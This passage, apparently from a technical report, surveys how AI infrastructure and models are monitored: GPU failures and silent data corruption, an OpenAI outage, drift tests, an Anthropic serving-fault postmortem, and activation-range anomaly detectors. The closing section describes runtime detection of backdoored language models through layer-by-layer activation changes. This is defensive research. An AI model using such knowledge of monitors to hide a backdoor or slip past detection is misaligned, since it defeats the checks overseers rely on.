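The automatic response grows with the size of the leak. According to NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System*, a leak in a tray of network switches makes the management software power off that tray and request an inspection. For a leak in the rack, the software cuts the power supply at once, and the building's control system then opens the circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves in both directions. A row-level leak cuts power to every rack in the row and stops its cooling unit. A false reading from a leak-detection rope can therefore shut down far more equipment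 than one from a tray. In a sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection*, a sensor reports a large leak on 17 January 2026 and no leak 101 seconds later. If a rack's power depended on such a reading, an operator would want to know whether the leak was real.

### When one failure stops every machine

Google's case against alerts on single machines depends on another machine being able to take over. But in a large training run, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so one failed chip can stop thousands of others.

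Hardware failures interrupted Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 about once every four hours. The run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) cites 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes 78% of the unexpected ones, or about 327, to hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives a higher rate of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but this seems to count every interruption, even the planned ones, because 54 days divided by 466 is 2.78 hours.

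That rate is consistent with reliable chips. The run took about 21 million GPU-hours, so there was one hardware interruption for every 65,000 GPU-hours, which is more than seven years of work for a single GPU. Meta also found that throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day, because warmer air around noon lowered the chips' clock speeds. A fixed throughput threshold tight enough to catch a 1% loss would have fired on ordinary days.

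ByteDance reports similar trouble. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of two faults a day per training task, each of which can halt the task for hours while engineers look for the faulty machine. The Minder system automates this search. A machine may also slow down without failing, which makes every other machine wait. *Guard* was built to find slow machines because the usual health checks mainly test whether a machine's results are correct and often miss slowdowns.

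### Wrong numbers without an error

Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. In an example from Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), a processor computed the size of a non-empty file as 0, so the software skipped the file. Much later, another program reported missing data, but nothing in the logs connected the loss to the faulty processor.

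The telemetry described so far is little help in detecting silent errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs at ByteDance that sometimes produced wrong results. The GPUs' clock speeds, thermal limits and status registers looked like those of healthy chips, and counts of memory errors did not correlate with the wrong results. A factory test would not have been enough either, because only 25% of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

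During training, silent errors sometimes cause jumps in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same starting point in which the loss jumped in six, at different steps each time. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases. But *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, finds that the loss often looks normal while the run is corrupt.

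In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two small language models during training. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a token draws on barely changed the loss at first, but they left the largest final deviation of any errors in the forward calculation. Errors elsewhere in that calculation caused bigger jumps that later faded. An alarm on sudden jumps would therefore catch the less harmful errors. The pattern may differ in large runs, because the models had only about 130 million weights and the experiment used one-off errors, whereas the faults at ByteDance recurred on the same chips.

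Operators therefore have to test the arithmetic itself. Meta (2022) compared testing machines out of service with running short tests alongside their normal work. According to Meta (2025), its Fleetscanner tool tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while Ripple runs tests of milliseconds to seconds during normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for software exceptions that point to one processor core, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all faulty chips that any of the three finds.

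Tests with standard calculations miss many faults because a chip may fail only on certain operations and values. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and one run went wrong. Their system, Aegis, checks the calculations in the real training job as it runs.

One of its methods checks matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, by calculating the sum of each row of the product in a second way. If matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives the same sums without using the product, as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 and fail the check.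 For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the product takes 64 billion multiplications and the check takes 16 million.

Rounding complicates this because training uses numbers with few digits to save time, so the two sums rarely agree exactly even on a healthy chip. Aegis takes its sums from more precise numbers inside the chip, before the final rounding, so it can detect errors about 10,000 times smaller. If a difference is still suspicious, the GPU repeats the calculation in idle time and compares every bit. Aegis also compares the results of calculations that training already carries out twice, and this method found 12 of the 18 incidents.

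Those 18 incidents, on 13 faulty GPUs, occurred over 35 million GPU-hours of work. Only three caused a visible failure. The checks slowed training by 0.86%. Other searches found one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the calculation that Aegis did not cover. Aegis also issued 21 warnings based on unusual values. Eleven of these warnings came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from one GPU that remained under suspicion.

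The reported recall of the different tests varies widely:

| Test | Chips or machines tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's diagnostics, Lei and colleagues | 8 that had passed earlier screening | 2 of 8 |
| Manufacturer's diagnostics, earlier figure cited by Lei and colleagues | Machines in production | About 70% |
| Synthetic stress tests, Zheng and colleagues | Defective GPUs at ByteDance | Under 40% |
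| Aegis, ten training runs per machine | The same 8 | 8 of 8 |

The choice of these eight machines favoured Aegis over the manufacturer's tests. Screening had already removed the faults that such tests find easily, and the machines had already shown corruption in training. The comparison supports checking real work as well as testing chips beforehand, but the 8 of 8 result does not show what share of faults Aegis would find across a whole fleet.

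It is also not known exactly how common silent data corruption is. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run to it, which agrees with the six cases counted in Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*. Google reported an event every week or two while training Gemini. ByteDance's rate was one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would be about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six cases are probably an undercount, since they include only corruption that interrupted the run, and most of ByteDance's cases did not cause an interruption.

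Engineers at ByteDance can replay the work when they suspect corruption. Zheng and colleagues divide the machines into two groups, give both the same data and compare the results. Because of rounding, the order of additions affects the result, so the software has to fix that order for two healthy groups to produce bit-for-bit identical results. The system has handled 40 incidents, and training usually resumes within an hour. Checking after every operation can locate a fault more precisely, but it made a run take nearly eight times as long. Heavy instrumentation also partly hid the faults in two GPUs by reducing their error rate, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

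### The telemetry that stopped ChatGPT

On 11 December 2024, a new telemetry service caused an outage at OpenAI. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how the company installed the service across its fleet to learn more about the state of its clusters, which are groups of machines that work together. OpenAI manages the clusters with Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, made up of the machines that answer customers.

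The new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. A cluster with ten times as many machines therefore produced up to a hundred times the load. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster, where nothing went wrong. It had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

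The machines needed the control plane to look up each other's network addresses. They cached recent addresses for up to 20 minutes, so everything kept working while the installation spread. When the cached addresses expired, programs could no longer find each other.

Alarms went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They could not remove the telemetry service because doing so required the overloaded control plane. They shrank clusters, blocked requests and added capacity until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. For a service with an objective of 99.9% availability, a total outage uses up the monthly error budget in 43 minutes. This outage lasted more than four hours, although not every product was down throughout.

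The alarm was early and the diagnosis was correct, but the operators no longer had a way to act. Process plants keep interlocks independent of the control system for this reason. OpenAI promised a similar safeguard, an emergency route to the control plane that works under any load, and a looser connection between the control and data planes. It also promised to introduce changes in stages and to monitor the clusters as well as the services. Each stage would have to last longer than 20 minutes, because stored addresses can hide a failure for that long.

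### Why a fleet resembles a plant

GPU temperatures have known limits, as the reactor's did, and the people who receive an alarm usually know how to respond, for example by moving traffic, replacing a part or restarting from a saved copy. Hardware alarms therefore have most of what the reactor's alarm limit required. Service-level objectives are less like plant limits because the operator chooses them, but latency and failed requests still have agreed meanings and can be checked from outside.

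No sensor detects silent corruption, but operators can still check for it by comparing a chip's results with a reference. The correct product of two matrices does not depend on which chip computes it, so a healthy chip can provide that reference, as the bath of known temperature did for the thermometer. There is often no such reference for the answers a language model gives its users.

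## Inputs and outputs: detecting drift in a deployed model

A model can respond quickly on working hardware and still give wrong answers because something outside it has changed. Before release, developers usually test a model on labelled examples, whose correct answers they know. The error rate they measure applies to live traffic only as long as that traffic resembles the examples.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how changes to a deployed model's inputs can make its predictions worse. The researchers worked at Google, where they had found models quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. In one of their examples, a model uses a number that another team computes slightly wrong, and it learns to compensate for the error. When the other team corrects the number, the model's predictions get worse because it is still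 compensating. In another example, a shop introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it still relied on for some products.

Neither change necessarily causes a software error. Sculley and colleagues sum up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because the importance of one input to a model's output depends on all the others. Similarly, if engineers set a spam filter's threshold by hand and later retrain the filter on new mail, the old threshold may no longer be right.

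Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing each label's share of the model's predictions with its share of the true outcomes. If a filter marks 30% of mail as spam and only 20% turns out to be spam, something has probably changed. They acknowledge that a useless model that always predicts the average would pass this check, but they still found it surprisingly useful. They also suggest setting alerts on the number of actions a system takes, such as bids in an auction, and monitoring every system that supplies the model with data.

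### Changed inputs and changed answers

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. When the lender tested it, 50% of applicants were under 30, 30% were between 30 and 50, and 20% were over 50. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The inputs have drifted, but the lender can't tell from this whether the model has got worse.

If the model is wrong about 10% of the youngest group, 6% of the middle group and 4% of the oldest, its overall error rate has fallen from 7.6% to 7.0%. If the rates are reversed, with 4% for the youngest and 10% for the oldest, the overall rate has risen from 5.8% to 6.4%.

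Now suppose the applicants are the same as before, but a recession makes people of every age default more often. This changes the relation between inputs and correct answers. The probability of an input X together with a correct answer Y is P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer for a given input. The new age mix changed P(X), whereas the recession changed P(Y|X). The model could be wrong twice as often without any visible change in its inputs or predictions.

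The frequency of each label and the inputs that go with it often change together. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a flu season changes how many patients have the disease and a mutation changes their symptoms. The paper argues that a monitor should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, whichever of the two they affect.

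### The population stability index

A common measure of drift in a single input is the population stability index. The operator divides the input's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

For the lender's applicants:

| Age | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
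|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 30 to 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so their product is never negative, and increases in one bin can't cancel decreases in another.

By custom, an index below 0.1 means the input is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and above 0.25 means a major change. The lender's index is 0.063, so it would do nothing. But the index would be the same whether the new age mix made the model better or worse, and it is 0 in the recession. The limits of 0.1 and 0.25 have no connection to harm comparable to that of the reactor's alarm limit, which came from the temperature at which its contents decompose.

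The usual limits are also the same for every sample size. If nothing has changed, random variation alone gives an average index of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n the number of new cases, as long as the reference sample is much larger. With 10 bins and 100 cases, this average is 0.09, and the index exceeds 0.1 more than a third of the time. With a million cases, random variation is negligible, but many real changes leave the index below 0.1. If a bin is empty, the index can't be calculated because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number, and the index then depends on the number chosen.

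### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test accounts for sample size. It assumes that the reference cases and the new cases come from the same population and calculates the p-value, which is the probability under that assumption of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Operators often flag a p-value below 0.05, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% per test.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as age. For each possible value, it finds the share of cases in each sample at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With n cases in each sample, a gap above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. This threshold shrinks as n grows, so with enough traffic even a trivial difference becomes significant. It is 0.19 for 100 cases and 0.019 for 10,000, so the lender's gap of 0.1 would be significant only in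 the larger samples.

An image has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel, and it wasn't clear how best to test them all for drift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The researchers used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating and shifting them, removing some or all of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, and each experiment was repeated on five random splits of the data.

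One method used the classifier's own output, the probabilities it gives to each of the ten classes. The researchers ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability separately. Ten tests at the 5% level would produce too many false flags, so they divided 5% by the number of tests and required a p-value below 0.005 from at least one of them. This is the Bonferroni correction. Another method trained a new classifier to tell old images from new ones, and flagged drift if it did better than chance. The table gives the share of altered sets that three of the methods detected:

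| Numbers tested | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Guesses of a classifier that separates old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues detected drift best overall by using output probabilities, which any deployed classifier already produces. The size of the change affected detection even more than the method did. Using output probabilities from 100 images, they detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, they still detected only 54% of small changes.

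The tests also flagged drift between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, a split that researchers had treated as random. The cause was the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. The drift did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

To find out whether a change is harmful, they suggest having a person label the new images that look least like the old ones, then checking how often the model is right on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, the alterations were mostly artificial, and each experiment tested a fixed set of images once, whereas a deployed model needs repeated testing.

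### Testing without an end date

False alarms accumulate when an operator repeats a test, as they do when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. If daily tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

The Bonferroni correction can be spread over time by giving each test a smaller share of the permitted 5% false-positive rate than the one before, so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. Under one of the schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, the hundredth test would get a false-positive rate of about 0.0003%, so only overwhelming evidence could trigger it. They show that this correction is stricter than necessary because successive tests use mostly the same data.

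Sequential tests avoid the problem by accumulating evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. Suppose the lender tolerates an error rate of 10%. One way to build a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true rate is higher. Each wrong prediction multiplies the money by 2.8, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

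In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 unit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. A monitor that alerts when the money reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it runs for years.

The monitor detects worse problems sooner. With these bets, the balance reaches 20 after about 20 predictions at an error rate of 30%, and after about 110 at 20%. At 12%, the balance tends to shrink, so practical methods adjust the stakes as they go. Even the best stakes for 12% would need about 1,400 predictions.

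Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for the fact that nobody knows the model's original error rate exactly. From a labelled sample, they calculate an upper limit U that the original rate is unlikely to exceed. As new labels arrive, they keep updating a lower limit L on the current rate, for example the lowest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. The alarm goes off when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. In one simulation, they used 1,000 labelled cases and an ε of 5 percentage points. U was then about 2.5 points above the measured rate, so L had to be about 7.5 points above that rate before the alarm went off.

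The method was tried on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digit within the image consistently did enough harm to set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest. Tests that look for any change would not have distinguished it from the others.

A sequential test can be slow to detect a failure that follows a long good period. If the test tracks the average error rate since the start, and a model's error rate jumps to 25% after 10,000 predictions at 5%, the average takes another 3,333 predictions to reach 10%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the first takes at least 1/δ steps on average, where δ is each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change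 detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another scheme, in which the average delay is shorter for more harmful changes.

Many older drift detectors lack such guarantees. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports that the popular detectors DDM and HDDM rely on rules of thumb or on arguments that assume a fixed sample size. A third, ADWIN, limits false alarms within one window of data, but the chance of a false alarm accumulates across windows as the stream continues. The paper also introduces PITMonitor, which checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match outcomes, for example whether 10% of the loans with a predicted default risk of 10% do default. PITMonitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and needs no reference period, so it can start with the first observation.

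*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to test several candidate settings of a system at once, and limits false alarms no matter how long the monitoring runs. In principle, an operator could use the results to switch to a setting that still meets the risk requirement.

### When the correct answers come late or never

These sequential tests need correct answers, and the lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* cites an argument that an effective model should change outcomes in this way, in which case drift can be a sign of success.

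*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for an excessive rise in error while limiting false alarms. Prediction-powered methods use a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. For example, the second model's labels might give an error rate of 6% across 10,000 predictions. On 200 cases with true labels, the second model's labels give 5%, but the true rate is 8%. Adding the 3-point difference to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The small number of true labels still limits the estimate's precision.

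*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, one of a family of methods that use disagreement between models, and it needs no labels from live traffic. Several models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on unfamiliar inputs. If they begin to disagree more on live cases, the training data probably no longer determines the answer, and the deployed model may be getting worse. A harmless change in the inputs should cause little extra disagreement, though an ordinary two-sample test would flag it.

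D3M's guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data can change, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the recession, the applicants and the predictions look the same as before, so no method that uses only these can detect that more borrowers are defaulting.

### Alerts that engineers ignore

Engineers who run deployed models complain mostly about too many alerts. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 of them for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, working on applications from banking to autonomous vehicles. Many had put alerts on every model input and output. If 100 independent alerts each fire falsely on 1% of days, at least one false alert arrives on about 63% of days.

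One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and remembered only one in years that had required getting up at night. Another team put two people on every shift, partly because new members panicked at the number of alerts. Its company had built a tool to show how often colleagues had ignored each alert. Most of these alerts would not count as alarms in an industrial plant, where an alarm must require someone to act.

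The engineers could measure almost anything, but one said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the conditions that trigger an alert. Another used drift measurements mainly to explain a loss of accuracy afterwards and doubted that they could prevent one. This engineer received the correct answers at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all.

The 18 engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues worried less about slow, natural drift than researchers might expect, because many teams retrain their models often, some every day. Sudden faults in the data, such as missing values or misplaced table headings, did more damage. Simple checks on ranges and formats can catch many of these faults. The engineers were recruited through professional contacts and online groups, so the figures are anecdotal and not estimates for the whole industry, but the complaints were similar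 across very different companies.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a later review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), still lists repeated and false alerts as an open problem. It covers 94 sources, including interviews and surveys of practitioners as well as the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was finding which component had caused a fault. Nine sources reported difficulty telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise, and 18 offered methods for detecting or measuring drift.

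There is little evidence on how well the methods work on live systems. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it on a live system. Naveed and colleagues find that evidence is especially scarce for generative AI, where most of it consists of vendors' claims. Most drift methods were designed for tables of data, such as the lender's. For generated text, operators often have another language model grade the answers.

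### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse, although the models' weights, the users and the world had not changed. The faults were in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Corrected on Anthropic's own service |
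|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Servers set up for very long texts handled ordinary requests | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | By 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

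The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests among servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

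The third fault had a longer history, going back to December 2024. A language model's software picks each new token from the most probable ones, and Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

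In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. It should only have made mistakes among the least probable ones, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) it returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

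Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Before releasing a change, the company ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked performance metrics, and tried the change on a small group of users. The benchmarks did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

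A benchmark can easily miss a fault like the first one. Suppose that a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the random variation. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 600 questions would be enough. A benchmark that ran only on correctly configured servers would not detect the fault.

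Service metrics would not have helped much either, since a poor answer still counts as a successful request. A test for drift in users' questions would have had nothing to detect. The corrupted output was the easiest to recognise, because Thai characters in an answer to an English question are almost always wrong, and spotting them doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the routine change made that day. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

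Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before it releases a change, and developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that answer customers, where they could catch faults in how requests are distributed. It still asks users to report bad answers, because their examples helped isolate the faults, and it plans tools that let engineers investigate these reports without weakening privacy.

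## Reading activations: from neuron ranges to probes

Activations have no design limits like the reactor's, so the first researchers to monitor them ran a trained network on familiar data, recorded its activations as the normal values, and flagged later inputs whose activations differed.

An image classifier must pick one of its classes even for a picture of something else. Many researchers had treated a low probability for the chosen class as a warning sign, assuming that a network would be less certain about unfamiliar images. But *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) reports that a network trained on three kinds of clothing often gave near-certain answers for images of a fourth kind too. Rejecting those images required a probability threshold as high as 0.9 or 0.99.

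### On/off patterns and boxes

A neuron is the part of a network that computes one activation. If the network replaces negative numbers with zero, each neuron is either on (above zero) or off. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored only the on/off patterns of one late layer, grouped by class, for all the training images that the network had classified correctly. When the network later assigned a new image to a class, the monitor flagged the image if its pattern was not among those stored for that class.

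A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so even an ordinary image may produce a new one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accepted patterns that differed from a stored one in a few neurons. They tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits, 119 of which the network misread. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Misread images among them | Share of all misread images |
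|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Allowing two differences reduced the false flags from 684 to 41, but the monitor then missed 100 of the 119 errors.

A second monitor, for stop signs, flagged 33% of images when it required an exact match. When it allowed three differences, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 55% of those. The published percentages are consistent with 11 flags and six errors in 240 images, so the 55% is a rough estimate.

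Henzinger and colleagues recorded the range of each neuron, which is closer to what a plant does with a sensor. In their small example, five training images of one class produce these activations in a layer of two neurons: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. The two ranges form a rectangle, or box. If the network assigns this class to a new image with activations (0.02, 0.45), the second value is above its range, so the point is outside the box and the system outputs "do not know" instead of the class.

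A single box can include a lot of empty space. If half the images of a class produce activations near (0, 0) and the other half near (1, 1), the box covers the whole square between them, including (0, 1), even though no training image produced activations near there. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divided each class into clusters of similar activations and drew a box around each cluster.

To test the method, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the remaining classes as new. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false flags, although larger boxes also accept more unknown images. For traffic signs, they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to show each neuron's full range, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

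*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats boxes and on/off patterns as two versions of one procedure. It also generalises the on/off version so that a neuron can count as on when its activation exceeds any chosen value, such as its average.

### Thousands of chances for a false flag

Both early monitors covered small layers. Suppose a larger layer has 4,096 neurons, and each leaves its range on 0.01% of normal inputs. If the neurons do so independently, all of them stay within range on about 66% of normal inputs (0.9999⁴⁰⁹⁶), and the monitor flags the other 34%.

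Real neurons are not independent. The monitor would flag 0.01% of normal inputs if all 4,096 neurons left their ranges on exactly the same inputs, and 41% if no two ever left their ranges on the same input. The actual rate is somewhere in between, and an operator can find it only by testing the monitor on normal inputs not used to set the ranges.

More data makes the ranges wider. If a range comes from n normal inputs, the next normal input has a 2/(n + 1) chance of setting a new minimum or maximum, because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. Reducing that chance to 0.01% per neuron therefore takes about 20,000 inputs. Reducing it to 1% for the whole layer would take about 815,000 inputs per box, again assuming independence.

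Clustering makes the boxes tighter, which helps the monitor catch unfamiliar inputs, but each box is then built from fewer examples and is more likely to exclude a normal input.

A simple remedy is to count how many neurons are out of range instead of raising a flag at the first one. For one set of tests, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) set each neuron's range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its normal values. A normal input then puts about 2% of the neurons out of range, or 82 of 4,096. The monitor could raise a flag only at 10%, or 410 neurons, so that a few odd readings would not trigger it.

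Another remedy is to measure distance in a way that takes account of how neurons vary together. Suppose that two neurons have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both inside a box that runs from −3 to 3 in each direction. But the first is ordinary for this pair, and the second is very strange. The Mahalanobis distance captures the difference:

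D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are the two readings and ρ is their correlation. D is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). The formula extends to thousands of neurons, but it assumes that normal activations form a single oval cloud around each class's average. The nearest-neighbour method makes no such assumption. It stores the activations of many training examples and measures how far a new input is from the closest ones, so the operator has to keep and search that store.

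*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines boxes, clusters and counting. It compares this method with the two distance measures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet-1K, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of familiar images that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. "Far" images, such as textures, are very different from the training data, while "near" images resemble it but belong to other classes.

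| Method | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 32% | 50% | 63% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 24% | 34% | 34% | 71% |
| Boxes, clusters and counting | 20% | 34% | 22% | 66% |

Even the best of these methods would flag two-thirds of ordinary ImageNet pictures to catch nearly all of the unfamiliar pictures that resemble them. Yahiaoui and colleagues also note that no method has performed best on every dataset and type of network.

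The methods work better as low-compute filters for grossly unsuitable inputs. Hinkamp and colleagues tested them on 12 tabular datasets using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their weakest version averaged 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods, and it was the fastest because the network had already computed the activations. However, they chose only datasets on which the network was at least 70% accurate.

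### Unusual activations in language models

Normal inputs to a language model vary enormously. A harmless request may produce activations that no earlier request did, simply because it is the first one in Welsh, while a request for help with fraud may produce ordinary ones. Recent work therefore looks for narrower kinds of abnormality, especially backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger in the input sets off.

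*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the last token's activations change from each layer to the next. It divides each change by its normal spread, so even a small deviation in a usually steady number can raise the score a lot. The method then combines the layers' scores, and the model declines to answer if the combined score exceeds a threshold. It covers all layers because the backdoor signal appeared in the middle of one model and near the end of another.

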